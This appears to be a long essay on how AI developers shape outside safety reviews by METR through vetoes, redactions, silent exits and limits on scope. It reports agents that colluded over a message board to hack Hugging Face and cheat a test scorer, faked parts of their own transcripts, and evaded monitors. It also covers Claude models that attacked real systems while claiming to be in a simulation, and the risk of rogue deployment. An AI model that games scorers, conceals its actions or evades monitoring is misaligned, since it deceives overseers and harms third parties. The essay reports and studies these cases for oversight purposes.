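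### Anthropic's edits to the Claude Opus 5.5 summary

Anthropic's arrangement with METR for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was different. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks to test whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could "review and edit the text", and METR approved the final version, which Anthropic published in its system card.

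On paper, this gives Anthropic more influence over wording than OpenAI had under its understanding with METR, since Anthropic could rewrite sentences as well as remove secrets. METR's protection was that it could refuse to sign. Its signature shows that it found the final text acceptable, but not whether the first draft was harsher.

The company also decides what text surrounds the summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports in its executive summary that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". METR had written that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, and Anthropic printed METR's disclaimer. But a reader who stops at the executive summary could easily think that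 outsiders had confirmed Anthropic's determination.

METR disclosed more about cuts in its later work for Anthropic than in the GPT-5.6 Sol report, from which readers learn only that METR saw nothing problematic in whatever changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed in October that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that METR had made only minor changes in response to its feedback. Two weeks later, under different terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. This time METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction power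 and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

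## Redacted company reports with a published outside review

METR's right in November 2026 to disclose redactions grew out of reviews it had been writing for Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic writes a risk report, METR reads an unredacted version, Anthropic publishes a redacted one, and METR publishes a review. When Anthropic marks cuts in its report, METR also says whether it thinks they were justified.

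In this arrangement, the company redacts its own report, and an outside reviewer who has read the redacted passages can describe them publicly. Anthropic still checks METR's review before publication. When a company instead has the right to approve a nonprofit's text, as OpenAI does with METR's evaluations, it can cut that text, and readers may never learn what kind of material is missing.

### The pilot review, step by step

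Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling severe risks from its models. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

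The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft with the proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. Anthropic asked for public comments on both the argument and the redactions, provided that the comments revealed nothing confidential. It also shared:

- an unredacted draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- sample data from the alignment tests it had run for the Claude 4 system card
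- the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 stayed below a higher danger level for autonomy

Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. Without that permission, confidentiality duties would presumably have kept the two testers from sharing their findings with each other.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that the model had no surprising features METR didn't know about, and that staff had never seen it underperform on purpose during training. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

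After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects. One was whether training had penalized the model for writing down bad intentions. A model trained that way may learn to leave them out of its chain of thought, which then becomes a poor guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic had first answered that this pressure was negligible. After METR's question, it investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

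METR's published review states that the models had been under this pressure "to a limited extent," citing Anthropic's private answers. This also supports METR's main objection, that Opus 4 could in theory do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. So readers got the substance of a confidential answer and learned that Anthropic's first answer had been wrong. They would probably have seen neither if the company had only approved a finished text.

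METR reviewed the version of 26 October, and Anthropic published the report and both reviews two days later. Anthropic had checked METR's review under their mutual NDA and changed nothing. METR relied on the same kind of informal understanding it had with OpenAI.

### What METR took on trust

METR planned to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them and looking for contradictions. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately.

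METR had interviewed one person by the time of publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. But one interview is a very weak check, because a single employee can't know everything about how a large model was trained, and the people who volunteer to be interviewed may not be the ones with the most awkward information to share.

METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure of how much computing power a model's performance would have required if algorithms had stayed the same. Its evidence that there were no internal complaints was Anthropic's statement that the company had received no reports of policy violations related to sabotage.

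Anthropic's mistake about training pressure looks like an honest one, and the company corrected it. But METR found the mistake by asking Anthropic, which was willing to check again. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewer could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little evidence to contradict it.

### METR's verdict on the pilot redactions

METR assessed the scope of the redactions, whether the public reasons for them were sound, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report.

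Anthropic had cut fairly little. The missing passages concerned how it filters training data, how it trains models, how models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers needn't suspect hidden cuts elsewhere.

Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both reasons. But METR recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had removed about how capabilities differed between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had given METR an estimate of effective compute growth and some details about Opus 4.1. METR thought the estimate and details themselves should stay secret, and that they were the only redactions material to its assessment.

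Readers of the pilot can therefore see where the gap in the argument is, which is much better than knowing only that Anthropic removed something. The claim that Opus 4.1 is about as safe as Opus 4 depends partly on details that only Anthropic and METR have seen, and the comparison with the older model depends on an estimate that METR could not verify.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's verdict on the redactions, which is the weak point of the arrangement. If METR had wanted to call a redaction unjustified, it would have needed Anthropic's approval to publish that. METR had no objections in the pilot, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have responded to one.

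### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In the pilot, readers saw only the final versions of Anthropic's report and METR's review, so they couldn't tell how much the report had improved under criticism. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the difference between the totals.

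METR changed this for the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received a draft on 11 February 2026, asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points and sent its own draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report and sent a new version on 3 March. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions on 12 March and recommended its review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

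Publishing an outside review of a redacted company report is arguably the best idea in the arrangement, and it doesn't require the company to reveal any secrets.

A review of the original report is more useful than a review of the revised one for judging the decisions Anthropic had already made about the model, because the original shows how well Anthropic reasoned before METR helped improve the text. Between the two versions, METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones and one it had already marked as resolved. One of the significant issues was that the report didn't specify clearly enough, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

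Anthropic had redacted five passages, each with a footnote giving a reason. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had only small complaints:

- Anthropic labeled four cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels but noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive.
- Anthropic made the fifth cut for "public safety reasons". METR would have added operational security to the label.
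- METR thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage at little cost.

METR thought that publishing the passages would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. Only someone who has read the passage can make the complaint about intellectual property, though it may seem pedantic. A company that expects such a check has a reason to label its redactions carefully.

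The review also includes information that Anthropic had given METR only in private. Anthropic's report described Opus 4.6 as much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR published this and added that it was now slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

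METR objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then privately gave METR some information about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without publishing that information. Readers therefore can't judge whether it resolved the objection.

Anthropic's check led to only one change in METR's own text: METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Readers can still see from the published wording that these changes may have been large enough to make the older model's good behavior weak evidence of how the newer one behaves.

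Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future checks to cover redactions only. Anthropic did allow METR to disclose throughout that a review was under way. This was a modest safeguard, because people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

### Evidence that never enters the report

METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development (R&D), the danger that AI could take over research and speed it up beyond control. METR had no specific redactions to judge in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but the section relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was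 right to leave this evidence out. It had made the same exception in March for information from private correspondence.

Judging redactions leaves a large gap, because a reviewer can examine a sensitive passage that a company wrote and then masked, but not the details it left out by writing only a short summary from the start. Readers know just as little in either case, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a company has withheld. Anthropic may well not have been trying to avoid review, since any report summarizes.

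The survey shows how a summary can go wrong. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as a no. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

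METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue. METR dropped the issue from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, and it again recommended that readers use the original. Anthropic redacted nothing from either version, although it still had its veto.

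METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any risky field of science. Anthropic let METR publish that the report's argument didn't support its conclusion, which is better evidence of METR's freedom than approval of a favorable review would be. Letting METR publish that the conclusion was wrong would have been stronger evidence.

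### What the Responsible Scaling Policy promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has provisions on redacting risk reports, selecting external reviewers, the reviewers' access, and the timing and contents of their reviews. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said, as quoted on the website ai-for-less-suffering.pages.dev, that reviewers would have "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" to the risk report and would conduct a comprehensive public review of Anthropic's reasoning, analysis and decisions.

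The promise of access is fairly strong, though "minimally" leaves Anthropic some discretion. The promise of a public review is harder to interpret, because a review can be public and comprehensive and still need the company's consent. Anthropic kept its veto over METR's reviews in May and October 2026. METR described the May review as part of a pilot, so Anthropic may not have considered it the kind of review the policy promises.

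The choice of reviewer also matters, because a company that can pick a friendly one has little need for a veto. In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy authorized the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board, to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. The power to request reviews suggests that not every report gets one automatically. All of these commitments are in a company policy that Anthropic has amended several times in 2026 and can amend again without asking a reviewer.

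### From a veto to redaction

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on this risk for METR in October, and their review was still subject to a veto. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Correspondence with Anthropic had revealed the errors about training pressure and the survey, so a review based on one document was less likely to find similar errors.

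In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic said it couldn't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not veto the conclusions, though it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

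METR used its deeper access to write two documents, both published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The other was the assessment of AI research at Anthropic from which the company redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic told METR it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

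METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Making the table was difficult because a clear description of some redactions would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure which was right. Redaction does the most harm when evidence is this ambiguous, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

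So METR gained freedom over its conclusions, but its readers lost much of the means to check them. In March, with a veto in force, Anthropic's review removed some detail about one minor issue. In November, with no reported veto, readers lost far more. This is probably because METR saw far more secret material than before and its conclusions depended on that material, not because the terms were tougher.

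### How late the reviews came

The dates below come mostly from METR's reviews and METR's list of its publications.

| Subject of METR's review | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 12 March 2026 | 29 days after METR received the first draft |
| February 2026 report, automated R&D | 8 May 2026 | About ten weeks after the report |
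| August 2026 report, misalignment | 20 October 2026 | 67 days after the report |
| August 2026 report, automated R&D | 5 November 2026 | 83 days after the report |

The pilot review came out on time because Anthropic held its report until the review was ready, about ten weeks after METR received the draft. The report covered models already in use, so waiting did not delay a launch. Anthropic's policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months. A review delayed by 83 days can appear when the next report is nearly due.

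Some of the delay improved the reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic in March and May partly because Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks or months without a major incident. A reviewer judging the model before launch would not have had that evidence. But an early warning threshold is supposed to give people time to act, and METR's opinion that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed one reached the public 113 days after the date it referred to.

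## Approving facts but not conclusions: the 2026 Frontier Risk Report

In the spring of 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports under a veto and also running a larger project in which no company could block the published text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

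The pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, such as OpenAI's approval of METR's evaluation posts. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) reported that it advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. METR has described the terms in unusual detail but doesn't appear to have published the agreements, so outsiders have only METR's account of them.

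### How the report reached the public

The procedure had five steps.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information, including how it used and monitored AI internally.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company, based on its own tests and analysis.
3. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose. It could have a fact removed, or have METR publish the fact without attributing it to the company.
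4. METR wrote the public report, combining the approved facts with public evidence and its own conclusions.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It told them explicitly that this was a notice and not a request for approval.

During the final week, METR made minor edits to correct inaccuracies or add information the companies offered. So the companies could get mistakes corrected without a veto, which weakens OpenAI's argument that it has to approve outside publications partly to ensure their accuracy.

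By then, a company would also have found it awkward to try to stop the report, because people outside METR and the four companies already knew what METR was about to publish. *Landmark new METR report* (80,000 Hours, 2026) is the transcript of a video about the findings that Rob Wiblin recorded on 15 May, four days before METR published them.

The companies had more influence earlier in the process, because the private reports came before the companies approved the facts. When a company decided what to release, it already had a good idea of what METR thought of it, though it couldn't know exactly what METR would write in public.

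### Where a fact ends and a conclusion begins

METR wrote that the companies could approve non-public evidence but "had no editorial control". This distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply.

Suppose a company's monitoring system flags suspicious actions by its agents, and staff look at only one flag in ten. That figure is a non-public fact, so the company may keep it out of the report. METR's opinion that the monitoring would miss a careful agent is a conclusion, so the company can't remove or change it. But without the figure, METR has to ask readers to trust its opinion. If METR makes the opinion more specific, such as by writing that staff ignore most flags, the company could object that METR has disclosed the fact. METR's summary of the terms includes no rule for settling such a dispute.

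METR reduced this problem by using a lot of evidence it could publish without anyone's consent. It tested public models as well as internal ones and drew on system cards and other public literature. Its collection of agent misbehavior combined public reports, incidents companies had reported privately, and cheating METR had caught in its own tests. A company could withhold its private incidents, but METR could still show that agents often misbehave.

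Having four participating companies also helped. METR could publish a conclusion about them as a group, or attribute an awkward fact to one of them without naming it. It is fairly hard to tell which of four companies is meant, at least for people outside the industry.

Anonymity made the report harder to interpret, though. METR could name public models such as Claude Opus 4.6 when describing cheating, but as 80,000 Hours pointed out, it didn't say whether it had tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Readers had to guess how METR's conclusions applied to that model.

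METR was much more specific about Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. David Rein, a METR researcher, had spent three weeks inside the company attacking that monitoring, in a collaboration that an Anthropic employee started separately from the pilot. METR reported, naming Anthropic, that Rein had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic evidently accepted this, which is the best public evidence from the pilot that a company will allow embarrassing facts to be published.

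It also left Anthropic looking worse than three companies that hadn't yet had such a test. Wiblin warned viewers against that inference, explaining that Anthropic was just the first to invite an outsider in. A cautious executive at another company might still conclude that doing so is a mistake. This is a good reason for METR to offer anonymity, even though readers learn less.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

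METR let any company leave the pilot silently until that company had approved non-public information for the report. Because the private report came first, a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to appear in the public report. METR acknowledged that a company could have withdrawn for any reason.

So a company could keep a very bad finding secret without a veto. If METR had found something far worse at one of the four companies, that company could have left, and METR couldn't have published what it had learned in confidence. METR could presumably still have written about the company's public models, but "silently" suggests that it couldn't have disclosed the departure.

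When companies can leave silently, problems can look rarer than they are. Suppose 100 companies join, and METR finds damaging evidence at 30 of them. Half of those 30 leave silently and everyone else stays. Of the 85 companies that remain, 15 have damaging evidence, or about 18%. A reader who takes the participants as typical would conclude that about 18% of companies have the problem, when the true figure is 30%.

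When more companies with bad results use the exit, the remaining companies look safer as a group. If 27 of the 30 companies with damaging evidence leave, only 3 of the remaining 73 have such evidence, about 4%, even though the industry is as dangerous as before. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know who left, or even whether anyone did. The real pilot involved far fewer companies, so these percentages show the direction of the error but not its size.

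There is a decent argument for keeping exits secret. Companies can also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a nervous lawyer or a shortage of staff time. Suppose that 7 of the 70 companies with nothing to hide leave as well. Of the 22 companies that leave in total, 15, or about two-thirds, have damaging evidence. If METR named them all, readers would reasonably suspect each one, and would be wrong about seven. A company that foresaw this might refuse to join, and METR would then see none of its evidence. If exits are secret, METR at least sees some of the evidence, and a company that stays long enough gets a private report that might help it fix the problem.

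If there were 100 frontier developers, METR could publish how many companies joined and how many finished, and readers would learn a lot about the selection effect without any company being exposed. There are only a handful, so people would soon guess the names. For example, the report doesn't cover xAI, and readers can't tell whether METR never asked xAI, xAI declined, or xAI joined and left. They have no particular reason to suspect the last, but if the numbers showed that a company had left, readers would suspect xAI, perhaps unfairly.

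All four named companies stayed in the pilot despite an unwelcome finding, which counts in the procedure's favor. But 80,000 Hours describes METR's main conclusion as applying to all four, so it didn't make any of them look worse than the others. A company with uniquely bad results would have had a much stronger reason to leave, and the pilot offers little evidence about what would happen in that case.

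### Redactions that METR didn't mention

In a redaction statement at the top of the report, METR told readers that, apart from the cases it noted, none of the companies had removed anything "important to our conclusions".

METR explained that this statement doesn't cover everything the companies removed. The companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a change only if it considered the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. A number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were cut without METR qualifying the statement or adding a note elsewhere.

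METR also set a "relatively high bar" for disputing the companies' redactions. So if METR thought a detail was unimportant, it was unlikely to fight for the detail or tell readers it had been removed. METR's judgment may well have been good, but only METR and the company concerned could check it.

Minor redactions can also matter when combined. Suppose ten details each make a claim slightly more convincing, and companies remove all ten. A reader who had seen them all might have been much surer of the claim, even though no single detail was important to it. METR did not make clear in its explanation whether it assessed the redactions one at a time or together.

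The lost details probably mattered more to other readers than to METR, which had already seen them. Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in a personal capacity for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra wrote that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions, and gave three reasons.

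- Companies need enough detail about each other's methods to try them on their own systems. Privately sharing such detail with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so they learn mostly from what is public.
- Scientists outside the companies can take part in setting safety standards only if they know what is going on. They also have less to gain than company employees from moving fast.
- Readers can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one only if they can see how it reached its conclusions.

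By this standard, details that add color are worth including. An engineer at Meta who wants to copy another company's monitoring system needs practical details that might seem unnecessary in a report about overall risk. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible because companies need to protect their intellectual property. The pilot's weakness was that readers couldn't tell how far METR had fallen short of complete openness.

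METR was less forthcoming about this weakness in its progress report to supporters. It ranked the *Frontier Risk Report* above all earlier outside assessments of catastrophic AI risk for rigor, and wrote that the project's breadth and access let it bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That may be a fair description of the technical work, but the progress report leaves out the silent exit and the unflagged redactions.

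### What METR did to stay on good terms

METR can do this work only if companies keep giving it access, and it openly acknowledged that this affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly to keep that access, and accepted redactions it might otherwise have resisted for the same reason.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it described as neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful writer would drop such claims anyway, but METR listed the omissions among the effects of its relationships with companies. This suggests that it would have kept some of the claims if it hadn't needed the companies' goodwill. METR did not indicate whether it had held flattering claims to the same standard.

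METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This is probably its biggest concession. A government official or job applicant who wants to know which company watches its agents most carefully won't find a ranking in the report, which is over 300 pages long. Companies care a great deal about how they compare with their rivals, so a published ranking might have pushed the worst one to improve. But that company would also have had the strongest reason to use the silent exit, which might have left METR with three companies to rank instead of four.

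One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary pilot in early 2026. METR wrote that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It still stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step toward a model that others could repeat.

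### The second exercise, from August to October

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, and Wiblin expected it to include any company willing to take part. So far the second round has been much narrower. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises, one from February to March and one from August to October. The later dates match METR's work inside Anthropic, which ended with the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

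Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. The staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The publication terms differed from the pilot's in several ways.

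| | *Frontier Risk Report* | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Control over facts | Companies could redact or anonymize non-public information | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Control over conclusions | No right to approve the public report | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions |
| Leaving early | Silent exit until a company approved information for release | No such option disclosed |
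| Disclosure of redactions | METR flagged those it judged highly relevant | METR had a right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Reported loss | Some supporting detail | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Readers may have lost more information this time partly because the report covered only one company. In the pilot, METR could publish a sensitive fact without naming the company it came from. But any internal fact in a report about Anthropic is obviously Anthropic's, so the company has to either approve it or remove it.

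According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR could still publish these estimates and its doubts about them, but an outside expert who suspects that the true share is 40% can't use most of the evidence that mattered most to METR to dispute its estimate.

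Whatever the contract allowed, a silent exit would have been hard by the end, because Anthropic had told the public on 15 October to expect METR's results. But this protection came only after METR had been at work for nine weeks.

Companies also had more reason to want outside evaluators by the autumn. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That should give METR more leverage in negotiations. But Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with several other organizations, and a company with several evaluators can more easily do without the one that asks for the most freedom.

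Some of METR's later work did not have the pilot's better terms. The GPT-5.6 Sol report in June still needed OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic could still veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October. The reviewers explained that their engagement predated Anthropic's announcement and that they expected different terms in future.

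## Investigations after incidents: control through scope and access

A company that sets an investigation's questions, dates, data and time limit decides much of what the investigators can find, so it can shape the report without vetoing or editing it. The silent exit in METR's pilot let a company keep a finding from the public after METR had made it, whereas limits on scope and access can prevent investigators from making one.

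The best-documented case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate through a message board and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the work at OpenAI in unusual detail, so readers can trace how several of the limits on the work affected the findings.

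### Seven questions and eighteen days

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and the investigators started that evening. The agreement covered seven questions, which were roughly these:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents get?
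3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the test itself, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehavior?

The first six questions closely resemble ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question with a useful answer. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be hacked in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a cheat. But OpenAI shares responsibility for this cause with ExploitGym's other developers.

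The agreement excluded causes for which OpenAI was solely responsible. The investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

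The investigators could not pursue at least one promising lead because it was out of scope. A researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from each other. If the researcher was right, part of the explanation lies in OpenAI's training rather than in a badly designed test.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The formal period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. The investigators weren't allowed to check whether this was the first time. OpenAI chose the end date because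 the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support this.

According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The 13 July end date therefore weakens one of the report's more reassuring findings. Many agents wanted to edit the records of what they had done, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded by then. They could not rule out that some succeeded later, when the agents had more access.

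The end date also made it harder to verify evidence from inside the period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained permissions that probably let them delete or change messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they had no transcripts from those later days to check.

Fortune reports that OpenAI's own 37-page report covers events from before the attack to the days after it. The 91-page outside report covers only the middle of that period, so readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI for the beginning and the end.

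### How more data changed the findings

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and the data improved a great deal.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Nothing with confidence, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was |
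| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI accepted, explaining that collecting everything would take substantially longer.

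During the second visit, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. If the transcripts had been a random 30%, the investigators would have had a 70% chance of missing any one-off event. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

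The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such fakes, though the ones found were small tests. A report based on the two planned days would have lacked this finding, which bears directly on the question about concealment. The investigators may have needed more time as well as more data to notice the fakes, since about 21 of the first 285 transcripts would have contained them if they were equally common there.

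The investigators warned in their second draft that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to address the problem. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the investigators had no disclosed right to them. They did have permission, agreed at the outset, to describe the scope and terms of their work publicly. This probably helped, because a company has a good reason to fill gaps in the data if it expects readers to learn about them.

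### Analysis by a model that took part in the attack

Most of the transcripts were very long, and three people could not have read them all in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model free, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. Between the first and third visits, OpenAI also increased tenfold the maximum rate at which they could process text.

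GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

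They do not appear to say whether they could have used another company's model. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to refuse, since the transcripts contained its models' raw reasoning.

The short schedule also left the investigators little or no time to use the results of three of the twelve automated searches they ran over the full set of transcripts. One of those three looked for agents evading security and monitoring systems, so on that subject the report relies on examples from the earlier search of 285 transcripts.

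The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. This was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it meant the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from existing transcripts and could not test how the model behaved when circumstances changed.

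In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It described them as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later re-ran the models from midway through the transcripts with some of the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the signs of a real target were stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. After this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and that the company's earlier claims had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

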